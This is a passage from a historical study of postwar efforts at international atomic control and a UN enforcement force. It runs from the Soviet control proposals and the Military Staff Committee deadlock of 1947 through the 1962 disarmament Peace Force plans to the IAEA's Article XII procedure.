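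The legal basis for using force was weak, since building an unlicensed plant or expelling inspectors is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. In July the United States had suggested that the treaty might define some preparations for atomic war as an armed attack, but the Commission did not adopt the suggestion. It also left open which violations were grave enough to justify force and who would decide. Even a clear definition might not have settled the matter, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties. A state that had signed the treaty would have found it harder to object, but one that had not could have argued that others had no power to widen their right to attack it.

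Besides closing a loophole, this right would have let each government judge for itself whether a violation justified war, which was the weakness that the Charter's drafters had seen in the League. A mistaken or dishonest accusation could have led to an attack before the Security Council had examined the evidence. A permanent member that attacked could then have vetoed a Council order to stop. In 1946 the right would have been worth most to the United States, the only country with atomic bombs and a large force of long-range bombers to carry them.

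The right of self-defence was of little use to small states unless a stronger state chose to help them, and it obliged no government to do so. The drafting committee had listed the passages on which its members disagreed. The recommendation on self-defence was not among them, though the Soviet delegate had taken no part in that discussion.

### The Soviet control proposals of 1947

According to OSTI, the Baruch plan was effectively dead by early 1947. The Security Council could not agree on the first report and returned the problem to the Commission in March. The Soviet delegation then offered twelve amendments, which the United Nations' *General findings (Part II, C) and recommendations (Part III)* (1947) presents alongside the original text. One Soviet proposal that year would have required inspection of all existing plants making nuclear fuel, including the American ones, as soon as the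 convention took effect. Gromyko later said he had accepted changes from other delegations, under which governments would set up the control agency beforehand and inspection would cover the mines at the same time.

On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union presented its fullest plan for control. An international commission within the framework of the Security Council would periodically inspect mines and atomic plants, check their accounts, and carry out special investigations of suspected violations. Governments would continue to own and run the plants. If the commission found a violation, it could recommend measures to the Council.

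This was a considerable advance on the draft of June 1946, which had contained no provision for inspection. But it returned to the arrangement the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had rejected. A national enrichment plant would no longer be a danger signal, and a government would have time to remove evidence between periodic visits. Hickerson later argued that inspection had to be continuous and had to extend beyond the sites governments declared. Special investigations could have met part of this objection, but only if the inspectors already had grounds for suspicion. A violator that was a permanent member of the Security Council could still have vetoed any punishment.

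The majority rejected the Soviet amendments and elaborated its own plan in a second report on 11 September 1947.

### The impasse and the suspension

In May 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission admitted in its third report that it had reached a stalemate. The majority asked the Security Council to approve its plan, which would have limited the veto. The US State Department (1948) recorded that on 22 June nine members voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against. The Soviet vote was a veto, so the plan was defeated. Canada then proposed only sending the three reports to the General Assembly. The Council agreed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining.

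By then American officials were also thinking about how the dispute looked, as Stalin had in 1946, when he treated the negotiations as a contest for opinion that he did not want to lose. In a 1948 paper the US State Department answered British complaints that Washington wanted to treat atomic energy "as an isolated issue", apart from conventional weapons. The department did want to give atomic energy priority, partly because the majority's poor record on conventional arms might weaken its strong record in the atomic talks. France and China were ready to sponsor the American resolution.

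On 4 November 1948 the Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, according to the declassified American chronology kept by ICAAD. It also asked the five permanent members and Canada to look for a basis for agreement. That autumn the Soviet delegation dropped its demand that the ban come first and proposed that a ban and a control convention take effect simultaneously. This removed one of the Americans' original objections, but the Soviet position on national ownership, periodic inspection and the veto did not change.

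Moscow was less flexible about limits on production. A draft directive from November 1948, included in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, instructed the Soviet delegation to treat a proposed system of production quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons, contrary to the British and American view.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. A month later the six governments reported that they still disagreed on fundamentals. The Western powers held that they were putting world security above sovereignty and that the Soviet Union was doing the opposite.

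The test ended the monopoly that Soviet delegates had complained about since 1946, but neither side changed its terms. In the Assembly debate on 23 November, Hickerson said the United States would support the majority plan until somebody proposed another that was clearly as effective. Clementis cited a newspaper report that the State Department was quietly reviewing its atomic policy, and accused the majority of repeating old arguments while it waited for the review's result. The Assembly adopted a French and Canadian resolution asking the six governments to continue their consultations. Wu dates the suspension of the negotiations to the same month.

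## The failed negotiations over Security Council forces, 1946 to 1948

While the atomic talks stalled over who could order the punishment of a violator, the same great powers were trying to organise the forces that would carry it out. Some of the same people took part in both negotiations. Gromyko spoke for the Soviet Union in both, and Ridgway and the other American officers who had discussed atomic reprisals with Baruch's staff in August 1946 sat on the Military Staff Committee. But the Committee's work concerned ordinary armies, fleets and aircraft, and none of the 41 articles it drafted mentions atomic weapons.

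### Fourteen months behind closed doors

On 16 February 1946 the Security Council instructed the Military Staff Committee, as its first task, to study Article 43 of the Charter from a military point of view. The Committee moved from London to New York in March and made little progress that year. In December the General Assembly urged the Council to speed up the creation of its forces, and on 13 February 1947 the Council gave the Committee until 30 April to recommend basic principles. The Committee delivered its report on the day of the deadline.

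The five powers took more than fourteen months to write down general principles that gave no figures for troops or aircraft. Baruch had expected at most a year's warning after a government seized an atomic plant.

Colonel Hodgson, the Australian delegate, blamed the delay partly on the Committee's procedure. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and thirty-ninth meeting* (1947), on 6 June, he complained that the Committee's officers had met in secret for over a year and had told the Council's elected members little except that the officers disagreed. Australia had asked for elected members to take part in the Committee's work, but they were not allowed to attend even as observers. The Committee had also decided to make recommendations only by unanimous vote, which the Charter did not require. Hodgson saw no reason for this rule, because the Committee only gave advice and could have attached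 a minority report to any recommendation.

His criticism was fair, but a different voting rule would probably not have changed the outcome. The Committee eventually sent the Council rival texts wherever its members disagreed, and the Council stalled on the first of them.

### What the five delegations agreed

The United Nations' *Article 43*, part of a reference work on how UN bodies have applied the Charter, reprints all 41 draft articles with the competing versions. The five delegations agreed on 25. The Soviet Union accepted two more, on how to set the overall strength of the force, provided the others accepted its position on national contributions. The delegations disagreed on the remaining 14.

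The agreed articles described a force made up of the best trained and equipped units of national armies, navies and air forces. The permanent members would contribute most of it at first, and other countries would add to it later. A country that could not provide troops could offer facilities or other assistance. Each government would supply, transport and reinforce its own contingent and keep reserves for it.

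Draft Article 19 was the most useful of these for atomic control. It recommended that the Council use its forces, whenever possible, early enough "to forestall or to suppress promptly" a breach of the peace. Under this article, the Council could have acted against an illegal atomic plant before it had produced a bomb. All five delegations accepted the principle, although in 1946 they had failed to agree on what should happen to a government that built such a plant.

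They also agreed that governments would keep considerable authority over their own troops. Each contingent would stay under exclusive national command until the Council called for it. The Council would then control it and the Military Staff Committee would direct its strategy, but its government would still appoint its commander and its national military law would still apply. Draft Article 40 allowed the commander to communicate directly with his government "on all matters", so a general who disliked an order could ask his government what to do. Neither the Soviet Union nor any Western power objected to this arrangement, which preserved the main weakness of national contingents.

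### Equal or comparable contributions

Draft Article 11 dealt with how much each permanent member should contribute. China, France, Britain and the United States wanted the five members to make "comparable" overall contributions, but with proportions of land, sea and air forces that could differ widely, so a country with a large navy could give mostly ships. The Soviet Union wanted the contributions to be equal in both overall strength and composition, though the Council could make an exception by special decision if a permanent member asked for one.

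Gromyko argued that the Charter gave the five powers equal responsibility for peace and equal rights on the Council, so they should contribute equally to its forces. If one country supplied most of the aircraft and another most of the ships, some would hold a predominant position and could use the force for their own purposes. He thought equal contributions would be easy because the Council needed only a small force, now that Germany and Japan had been defeated and the General Assembly had called for a general reduction of armaments.

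Herschel Johnson, the American delegate, had given the opposite view two days earlier at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and thirty-eighth meeting* (1947). He wanted a mobile force that could strike quickly at long range, modelled on the carrier groups, amphibious forces and long-range bombers of the war against Japan. Only some permanent members had such forces, and he thought those members should provide most of them. The others could make up the difference with larger contributions of other forces, or with facilities. The French delegation considered it "Utopian" to expect contributions equal in quantity and quality. Hodgson found it unthinkable that the UN should have no aircraft carriers just because one great power had none.

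Hodgson's example shows how the Soviet rule would have worked. Under draft Article 13, which all five had accepted, nobody could urge a country to enlarge its forces or create a new kind of force in order to contribute. If contributions also had to match in every component, each country could give only as much as the one with the least to spare, and the total for each component would be five times that amount. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

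| Component | What the five could spare | Total if all match the smallest | Total if each gives what it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 6, 5, 4, 4 and 3 | 15 | 22 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,500, 900, 600, 200 and 50 | 250 | 3,250 |
| Aircraft carriers | 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0 | 0 | 5 |

The rule removes only about a third of the divisions, because the five armies in the example are of similar size, but it removes more than nine tenths of the aircraft and all of the carriers. The carrier result was close to the real situation, since neither the Soviet Union nor China had an aircraft carrier in 1947.

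Gromyko answered that the exceptions made his rule flexible. In the example, the Council might set the standard at 600 aircraft and excuse the two members that could not reach it. Three countries would then provide 600 each and the other two 200 and 50, for a total of 2,050. But the Council had to approve each exception, and any permanent member could almost certainly have vetoed it. The exceptions were also for countries that found the standard too high, and Gromyko did not suggest that a country with more aircraft might use one to exceed it.

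Requiring equal contributions would have done no harm if the Council needed only 250 aircraft, so the quarrel over equality was partly about how large and mobile the force should be. The Soviet Union was strongest on land, and the United States at sea and in the air. Comparable contributions would have made the Council's long-range striking power mostly American, while equal ones would have kept it small. The Western powers had the better argument about effectiveness, but Gromyko's worry about dominance was reasonable, because a government that supplied nearly all the bombers and carriers could stop an operation by withholding them.

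### Air contingents and recall in an emergency

Article 45 of the Charter requires members to keep air contingents ready for urgent action. In draft Articles 16 and 25, the four powers other than the Soviet Union wanted the agreements on forces to account for this duty from the start, and wanted the aircraft kept ready enough to meet it. The Soviet Union wanted the Security Council to set the strength and readiness of the air contingents within the limits of agreements governments had already signed. Gromyko said the dispute was more about timing than principle.

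Timing mattered because the forces were meant to act quickly. The Soviet text would have postponed the question until the agreements were in force and then left it to another Council decision, which any permanent member could block. At Dumbarton Oaks, Gromyko himself had wanted aircraft that the Council could use without delay.

In the dispute over draft Article 17, France and China wanted governments to have the right, in self-defence or in a "national emergency", to take back the forces they had promised, provided that they resumed their obligations as soon as possible. In an unusual alignment, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all rejected the proposal. Gromyko objected that a government could call almost anything a national emergency and use its contingent for purposes unrelated to international peace.

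The French delegation raised the subject for a military reason. The officers directing an operation would need to know where the promised units were and when they could arrive ready to fight. The French thought the Council would be defenceless if governments could use those units freely until it called for them. Their text was meant to limit governments' use of the units to two cases, but the phrase "national emergencies" was so vague that it might have excused the behaviour they feared. Without such an article, the agreements would have had to settle the matter country by country.

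### Withdrawal, bases and rights of passage

The delegations also disagreed on how soon the Council's troops should leave after an operation. The four powers proposed in draft Article 20 that forces return "as soon as possible" to the places named in their agreements, on dates set by the Council. The Soviet text required them to return to their own territory within 30 to 90 days unless the Council decided otherwise. Draft Article 21, which only the Soviet Union supported, allowed up to 30 more days for forces still in countries that had let them pass through or use facilities, so some troops might have stayed abroad for 120 days.

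Gromyko pointed out that the two versions of draft Article 20 would have given the veto opposite effects. Under the four-power text, the Council had to vote to bring troops home, so a permanent member could keep its army in another country by vetoing the date of departure. Under the Soviet text, the Council had to vote to let troops stay, so any permanent member could force them to leave by vetoing an extension.

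His objection to the four-power text was sound, but the Soviet deadline would have created its own problem for atomic control. If the Council's troops had occupied an illegal atomic plant, and destroying it completed their task, they would have had at most 90 days to leave. If other Council members had wanted the troops to stay longer to prevent the government from rebuilding, a single permanent member could have blocked it. The text did not explain who would decide when the task was complete, and a permanent member might have vetoed that decision too.

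The argument over bases was closely related. China, Britain and the United States wanted each agreement to include a general guarantee of passage and of the use of a country's available bases, followed by details of particular sites. France preferred to list the bases and add others through later agreements. Johnson cited the Pacific war, in which American forces had needed supply bases along the way and others near the enemy. He also thought it useful that some contingents would already be stationed in different parts of the world.

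Gromyko replied that the Charter mentions assistance, facilities and rights of passage but not bases. He argued that a country that let foreign troops use a base would lose some of its sovereignty, and that the great powers could use the troops to put pressure on it. He wanted a separate agreement for each case and no general guarantee. The other four added an article letting a country keep sovereignty, control and command over any base it provided, but the Soviet Union rejected this too.

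The Soviet delegation also wanted contingents to stay within their own countries until the Council called for them. It made an exception for the territory of former enemies, where the victors had special rights under Article 107 of the Charter. Soviet, American, British and French forces could therefore all have remained in occupied Germany. The rule would have restricted the United States and Britain more than the Soviet Union, because they relied much more on bases in friendly countries overseas.

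Gromyko added that some countries had kept troops abroad for decades as "uninvited guests". Small states had good reason to worry about this, but the Soviet Union was an awkward advocate for them. In January 1946, according to the first United Nations yearbook, Iran had complained to the Council that Soviet officials and troops were interfering in its internal affairs.

A force confined to home territory would also have been slow to reach a distant violator. Gromyko claimed that equal contributions would solve this by placing a similar force in each of the five countries. That would have helped in Europe and East Asia, but much less in South America or southern Africa.

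### Who disagreed with whom

On draft Article 31, France sided with the Soviet Union in wanting any country that could not equip its own contingent to ask the Council for a special exception. The other three delegations would have let the Council arrange for another country to supply what was missing. Gromyko feared that a rich country could use such supplies to influence a poor one.

Britain and France wanted the Council to be able to appoint separate commanders-in-chief for land, sea and air under a supreme commander. The United States, China and the Soviet Union thought that providing for an overall commander was enough for the time being. The Charter's drafters had left the question of command open in 1945, and Gromyko did not consider it urgent.

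The table groups the 14 disputed articles by subject.

| Draft articles | Subject | Division among the five |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 28 | Size of the permanent members' contributions | Soviet Union against the other four |
| 16 and 25 | Strength and readiness of air contingents | Soviet Union against the other four |
| 20 and 21 | Withdrawal after an operation | Soviet Union against the other four |
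| 27, 33 and 34 | Control of bases, distribution of forces and notice of their movement | Soviet Union against the other four |
| 26 and 32 | Bases, rights of passage and peacetime location | Three texts: Soviet; French; American, British and Chinese |
| 17 | Recall in an emergency | China and France against the other three |
| 31 | Help with supplies | France and the Soviet Union against the other three |
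| 41 | Commanders | Britain and France against the other three |

The Soviet Union stood alone on nine of the 14 articles and was the only member to attach conditions to its acceptance of the two articles on overall strength. In the two disputes with three texts, the French position was much closer to the American and British one than to the Soviet one, as Gromyko observed. The Soviet position was therefore the largest obstacle to agreement in the Committee. The other three disputes were less serious, but they show that the Western powers had not settled how to supply the force, who should command it or when a government could take its troops back.

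### The Council debates of June and July 1947

The Council first considered the 25 articles on which the Committee had agreed, and provisionally adopted them all between 18 and 30 June, some with small changes. It added an interpretation to draft Article 18, confirming that only the Council could call for the forces and that it could use them only for tasks under Article 42 of the Charter. It then turned to draft Article 11.

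Several delegates found it hard to discuss how to divide a force whose size they did not know. Hodgson had already complained that the report neither gave a total nor clearly described the force's tasks, which planners needed to know to work out a total. On 25 June the Council asked the Committee for a provisional estimate. The Committee replied five days later, and *Estimates of Police Force for U.N.O* (1947), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Chronicle (Levin), printed the main figures. Each country's estimate is for the whole force, not its own share.

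| Estimate by | Divisions | Combat aircraft | Battleships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 3,800 | 3 | 6 |
| Britain | 8 to 12 | 1,200 | 2 | 4 |
| France | 16 | 1,275 | 3 | 6 |
| China | Agreed with Britain | Agreed with Britain | Agreed with Britain | Agreed with Britain |
| Soviet Union | None in June | None in June | None in June | None in June |

The United States also proposed 15 cruisers and 90 submarines, while Britain proposed six cruisers. The American delegation stressed that its figures were tentative. The Soviet delegation refused to offer even a preliminary estimate until the Council had decided on general principles. It submitted its figures in July, after the other four delegations.

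The Western estimates differed widely, especially for aircraft. The Americans wanted about three times as many aircraft as the British or the French, which fits Johnson's call for a mobile striking force. If the five permanent members had split the American total equally, each would have owed four divisions and 760 aircraft. The British total would have required only 240 aircraft from each. An equal split could not have supplied the carriers in any of the three estimates, because two of the five countries had none.

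The figures did not settle the dispute over draft Article 11. The Council asked the Committee what it meant by an "initial" contribution and received an answer on 7 July, but still could not agree. It adjourned the discussion on 15 July without considering the 13 other disputed articles. The subject stayed on the list of matters before the Council, but the Council did not take it up again.

### A force for use against smaller states

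None of the agreed articles expressly ruled out action against a permanent member, but the planners seem to have assumed that it would not happen. Van Langenhove, the Belgian delegate, drew attention to this on 4 June. In draft Article 5, the Committee had reasoned that the "moral weight" and potential power behind a decision to use the force would be very great, and would affect how large it had to be. Van Langenhove traced this reasoning to the veto, since few governments would dare to defy a decision that all five permanent members had supported, and a modest force would therefore be enough.

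Belgium's representative concluded that the Committee had left out threats and attacks by a great power, so the system would not apply to the only wars likely to break the peace of the whole world. He formally recorded Belgium's reservation, arguing that Chapter VII of the Charter made no exception for such wars.

This was Van Langenhove's interpretation of the report, but the Soviet delegation's written comments support it. The delegation explained that the five permanent members could contribute equally because the overall force "will not be too large". Gromyko said much the same in his speech two days later and did not dispute the Belgian interpretation. The American position was less clear. Johnson spoke of using force anywhere in the world, and 3,800 aircraft would have been a great many to use against a small country. But the American Joint Chiefs expected the veto to shield a great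 power, and Johnson did not propose a way around it.

Hodgson objected to draft Article 5 for a different reason. He said that the moral force behind the League of Nations' decisions had proved to have very limited value, and that the Council's forces should be fully adequate to their task whatever moral weight they carried.

A force planned on these lines could have enforced an atomic treaty only against smaller states. Even without the veto, twenty divisions would have been far too few to defeat the Soviet army on its own territory. To enforce a treaty against the Soviet Union, the Council would therefore have needed a much larger force than the Committee was designing, as well as the end to the veto on atomic violations that Baruch demanded. Yet the Soviet control plan of 11 June 1947 also relied on the Council to act against violators. Gromyko presented it five days after explaining to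 the Council why its forces could not yet be organised on the terms the other powers wanted.

### Ridgway and the American contribution

George Marshall, the American Secretary of State, asked the American officers on the Committee to justify the forces the United States planned to offer. He wanted reasons that would persuade the American delegation to the General Assembly to support the proposal. Ridgway (1947) gave the Army's answer on 19 September in *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces*, a secret memorandum to Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff. Marshall read it the same afternoon.

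Ridgway recommended a corps of two divisions, with 50,000 to 60,000 men. The Joint Chiefs had already approved the Army's share. He described the corps as the smallest Army unit that would suit American power and prestige, fight effectively for long periods and provide the hospitals, postal service and recreation that Americans expected for their soldiers.

Ridgway also thought it was in America's interest to keep the contingent as small as his other requirements allowed. Once Congress had approved the contingent and the Council had called for it, the troops might go anywhere in the world, and the United States could not use them elsewhere even if its own interests required it. The Army would have to "write it off" from its available forces.

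France and China had tried to address a problem very similar to the one Ridgway feared in draft Article 17, which would have let countries take back their troops in a national emergency. This right would have reduced the loss that worried him, but the United States had opposed the article. American officials may have thought, as Gromyko did, that other countries could abuse the right too easily. Ridgway preferred to limit the risk by limiting the number of troops.

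Concerns about command made a corps the smallest acceptable American contingent. A corps would have its own senior American general, responsible directly to Washington and subject only to the operational control of an allied commander-in-chief. Ridgway expected that a smaller unit would almost certainly serve under a second foreign officer, ranking below the commander-in-chief. If that officer were Russian, Ridgway wrote, he would use American troops with "a brutal disregard" for their lives and for civilians. American public opinion might then force the contingent's withdrawal, and the whole UN operation could collapse.

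Two divisions were a tenth of the 20 that the United States had proposed in June for the whole force. The two figures were not necessarily inconsistent, because Ridgway was writing only about the Army, and under the American principle of comparable contributions the United States could have offered fewer soldiers and more ships and aircraft. But if the other four permanent members had supplied the remaining 18 divisions, they would have had to give an average of four and a half each. If those four had each offered two divisions as well, the total would have been ten, half the American estimate but within the British one.

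The offer was also modest in manpower. At Ridgway's ratio of 25,000 to 30,000 men per division, including supporting troops, a force of 20 divisions would have had 500,000 to 600,000 men. The American share would have been a small part of even the reduced postwar army.

Ridgway's memorandum bears on the common claim that the Security Council got no forces because the Soviet Union alone refused. The claim is largely true of the vote over principles, since the Soviet Union rejected draft Article 11, which the other four permanent members supported, and the Council went no further. Ridgway cannot have caused that failure, because he wrote two months after the Council had stopped. He was also defending an American contribution.

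The claim is much weaker if it means that the other powers were ready to place their troops at the Council's disposal and leave them there. The American Army wanted to lend as few men as it decently could, under an American general who answered to Washington. It expected that public opinion might bring them home mid-campaign. Soviet agreement to comparable contributions would have let governments begin negotiating the actual agreements, but it would have removed none of these reservations, and the American agreement would still have needed the approval of Congress. Ridgway and Gromyko both feared that the other side would dominate the force. Gromyko insisted on equal contributions to prevent this, while Ridgway relied on a national chain of command.

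Gromyko blamed the slow progress on delegations, chiefly the Western powers, that had made proposals incompatible with the Charter. The Americans denied being at fault. Hodgson was willing to believe them but did not assign blame, because the Committee had met in secret and nobody outside it could be certain. The published texts show what each delegation finally supported, but not how far any government would have gone to keep a promise of troops.

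### The letter of July 1948

The Committee continued to meet after the Council had given up. By 31 July 1947 all five delegations had submitted estimates of the force's strength and composition, and a sub-committee began informal talks to reconcile them. It reported on 23 December, and the full Committee spent much of the first half of 1948 considering the results.

In *Letter dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman*, Vasiliev (1948), the Committee's Soviet chairman, told the Council's president that the Committee could not finish reviewing the force's strength, or make further progress towards the agreements required by Article 43, until the Council had settled the disputed principles in the 1947 report. Ten days earlier, the Soviet Union had vetoed the majority's atomic control plan in the Council. By then the Council had not discussed its own forces for almost a year.

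## Later plans for a UN force and what replaced them, 1948 to 2026

In a speech at Harvard on 10 June 1948, Trygve Lie, the UN's first Secretary-General, proposed a UN Guard of 1,000 to 5,000 men, whom he would recruit himself. It would be much smaller than the force the Military Staff Committee had been discussing and would not depend on the Committee, which told the Security Council three weeks later that it could go no further. That September, members of the Zionist group Lehi murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine. Lie then sent the General Assembly a plan for 800 lightly armed men, 300 serving permanently and 500 in reserve in their own countries. They would protect UN missions, watch over truces and guard polling stations.

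The Guard would have been a standing international force whose men no government could have recalled. But Lie promised that it would not carry out enforcement action, and 800 men with side arms could hardly have done so. The Soviet Union still objected that the Charter allowed the UN no troops except those promised under Article 43, and the Western powers showed little enthusiasm. In 1949 the Assembly approved only a non-military Field Service of about 300 people to drive vehicles, run radios and guard buildings.

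### Korea and Uniting for Peace

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet delegate had been boycotting the Security Council since January because the defeated Nationalist government still held China's seat, so he was not there to cast a veto. Within two weeks the Council found a breach of the peace, recommended that members help South Korea, and asked those sending troops to put them under a unified American command.

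Sixteen countries sent combat units to Korea, where they fought under the UN flag. Truman chose their commander, General Douglas MacArthur, and dismissed him in April 1951 without needing the Security Council's consent. The Military Staff Committee played no part. Ridgway, who in 1947 had worried about American soldiers serving under a foreign officer, succeeded MacArthur and took command of the foreign units.

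The Soviet delegate returned to the Security Council in August 1950, and the United States looked for a way to act if he used his veto. On 3 November the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. Any seven Council members (now nine) can call the meeting, and no permanent member can block it.

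The resolution was of limited use for atomic control. The Assembly can only recommend action, so no government has to obey. The Assembly also claimed the right to recommend armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A secret atomic plant would more naturally count as a threat to the peace, for which the resolution allowed only milder measures, such as an embargo.

The resolution also asked every member to keep some of its own military units trained and equipped for quick service with the UN. These units resembled the national contingents of Article 43, except that a government signed no treaty, promised no numbers and could refuse any request. Few governments named specific units even on these terms. Several pointed to troops they already had in Korea or had committed to regional alliances.

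In 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt, the Assembly used Uniting for Peace to authorise a different kind of force, which Levin identifies as the first peacekeeping operation. About 6,000 soldiers from smaller countries went to Egypt under a UN commander, with Egypt's permission, and left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew its permission. The UN had obtained international command of the force by giving up coercion, and a state violating atomic controls would never have agreed to admit such a force.

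### The Peace Force in the American disarmament plan

In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed that all countries abolish their armed forces within four years. The proposal revived the question of an international force, because no national army would be left to punish a state that secretly rearmed. John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946, discussed such a force with the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin through the summer of 1961.

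On 20 September the two governments published their agreed principles. Zorin and Stevenson (1961) reported to the Assembly, in *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*, that each state would keep only the non-nuclear weapons and forces it needed for internal order. Each would also supply "agreed manpower" for a UN peace force able to deter or suppress any use of arms against the UN's purposes. Inspectors would go wherever they needed to, and no government could veto their access. The statement did not settle who would command the force or order it into action.

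Moscow had accepted the whole American text except one sentence, which would have let inspectors verify the weapons a state kept as well as those it destroyed. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Dean advised Washington to drop the sentence and restate the American position in a separate letter. They thought a refusal at that point would look like a pretext for avoiding agreement. They also wanted the press to understand that disarmament was not "just around the corner". The agreed principles were therefore partly a way of restarting talks, and the American negotiators knew that a serious disagreement remained.

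Five days later President John F. Kennedy presented an American programme to the Assembly. The U.S. government's *Freedom From War* (1961) explained that nations would be unlikely to give up their means of protecting themselves unless something else could protect them, and proposed a UN Peace Force to do so. An outline treaty of April 1962, which the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) printed in full, set out the details of the force, which would grow as national armies shrank.

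| Stage | American and Soviet forces | Nuclear weapons | UN Peace Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, three years | 2.1 million men each; major weapons cut by 30 per cent | States stop making fissile material for weapons | Governments agree on its mission, size, command, finance and arms |
| II, three years | Half as many men; major weapons down to 35 per cent of the original number | States reduce their stocks and register what remains | Begins within the first year and grows |
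| III, length to be agreed | Only what internal order requires | States eliminate the rest | Grows until "no state could challenge it" |

In the first stage of the American outline, governments would study whether they could promptly conclude the Article 43 agreements. They would then settle nearly everything on which the Military Staff Committee had stalled, including the force's composition, location and command. The five permanent members had failed to agree on general principles in more than two years, and the outline gave a larger group three years to agree on both the principles and the details.

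The Peace Force would also have become strong enough only very late. At the start of Stage III, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have had about a million men, a third of their major weapons and a registered nuclear stockpile. For the first six years, neither could have been stopped from cheating except by the other. In practice the plan would have relied on a balance between the two until the last cuts left the UN stronger than either, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on spreading atomic plants among countries.

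Those last cuts were hard to time, because a government would hesitate to destroy its remaining nuclear weapons before the Peace Force could protect it, but a force without nuclear weapons could hardly coerce a state that still had some. The American outline specified only that the force would have "agreed types" of arms. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1279th Meeting* (1962) records Zorin's complaint that the American plan would remove nuclear weapons only from national arsenals. He said this would allow international forces to have them, and that Washington intended it to. Eberstadt had considered giving a UN force physical possession of any remaining atomic bombs in 1946, but by 1962 the two governments still had not agreed whether such a force should have nuclear weapons.

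### Where Washington and Moscow parted

The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 also provided for UN forces, but it followed Article 43 much more closely. Governments would conclude the still-missing Article 43 agreements with the Security Council before the treaty took effect. Each country's contingent would stay on its own territory and serve under its own commanders. After disarmament, the Council would draw on the police or militia that each state kept, an idea Soviet delegates had put forward at the United Nations in 1961.

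Those police units would have had only light firearms, which might have been enough if nobody else had anything heavier. But their command would have been slow to act, because representatives of the communist, Western and neutral states would have led the units jointly and had to agree on every decision. Khrushchev was then proposing such committees, called "troikas" after the Russian three-horse sled, for many international bodies. Time's *The Three Horses* pointed out that the rule of unanimity gave Moscow a veto at every step. Under the draft treaty, a great power could have blocked an operation in the Council, and its group's representative could have blocked it again in the command.

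The American outline was less clear about the veto. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, told the First Committee in November 1962 that it would be a great problem if a permanent member could veto the use of the force after everyone had disarmed. Without a veto, governments would have to decide whether the General Assembly should give the order, and by what majority. Dean left these questions to the negotiators in Geneva. The United States was now proposing a force, which Baruch had not asked for, but it did not insist on the vote without a veto that he had demanded.

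The veto could also block the move from one stage to the next. Under the April outline, a permanent member of the treaty's Control Council could declare that the conditions for the next stage did not exist. After an extension of up to three months, the dispute would go to the Security Council, which had to find that the conditions did exist before disarmament could continue. Unless the Security Council treated this as a procedural matter, any of its permanent members could have halted the process. The United States could lawfully have kept its last nuclear weapons this way, as Kenney had hoped in 1946, and so could the Soviet Union. The American delegation later amended the transition procedure and informed the Assembly of the change in the United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962).

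The negotiators never got as far as the Peace Force because they disagreed about the first stage. The Soviet Union wanted to close foreign bases and destroy nearly all bombers, missiles and other means of delivering nuclear weapons, all within 15 months. The United States wanted to cut every major type of weapon by the same percentage. Dean argued that the Soviet sequence would leave the United States cut off by its oceans and unable to answer a call for help, even from the UN. Zorin replied that troops could now cross the Atlantic with little difficulty, and that the United States would gain most from eliminating long-range weapons because nobody could then attack its territory.

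They also disagreed about inspection, on the point McCloy had set aside. The American outline would have divided each country into zones. A government would declare the total forces in each zone, and other governments would choose which zones to open to inspectors. By the end of Stage III, inspectors would have seen the whole country. This would have made hiding stocks risky without exposing every base at the start.

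The Soviet government called inspection of retained weapons "control over armaments". It feared that Washington wanted such control in place of general disarmament, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*. Khrushchev told McCloy in July 1961 that verification should match the reductions in each stage, according to the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). The next year, Zorin said more bluntly that a full inspection of armies that nobody was reducing would not prevent war.

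In September 1962 Gromyko, by then foreign minister, suggested that certain missiles might be kept until the second stage. Dean thought this offered a considerable chance of progress, but no agreement followed, and from 1963 the two governments mostly negotiated narrower treaties, such as a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977) still listed both drafts among the texts that governments cited most often.

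### How the atomic agency deals with a violation

By then governments had set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 and needed no force. Governments run their own dangerous plants, which Baruch's Authority would have owned, and the Agency's inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. An enrichment plant is therefore not a warning sign in itself, and the inspectors have to show that a government has hidden something or broken its safeguards agreement.

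Article XII of the Agency's Statute sets out what follows:

1. The inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, now a body of 35 states.
2. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the government to put it right at once.
3. The Board reports the matter to all the Agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
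4. If the government does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear help from the Agency and its members and ask for the return of material and equipment.
5. The Agency may also suspend the government's rights of membership.

No state has a veto on the Board, which can make its finding by a simple majority. But the Board's own penalties mainly take back what the Agency or its members have given, so they have little effect on a country that has built its own plants. Only the Security Council can impose stronger penalties, under Chapter VII of the Charter, and any of its permanent members can veto them. These members are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers. They do not have to put their weapons programmes under the Agency's inspection, so its procedure does not cover the violators that Baruch feared most.

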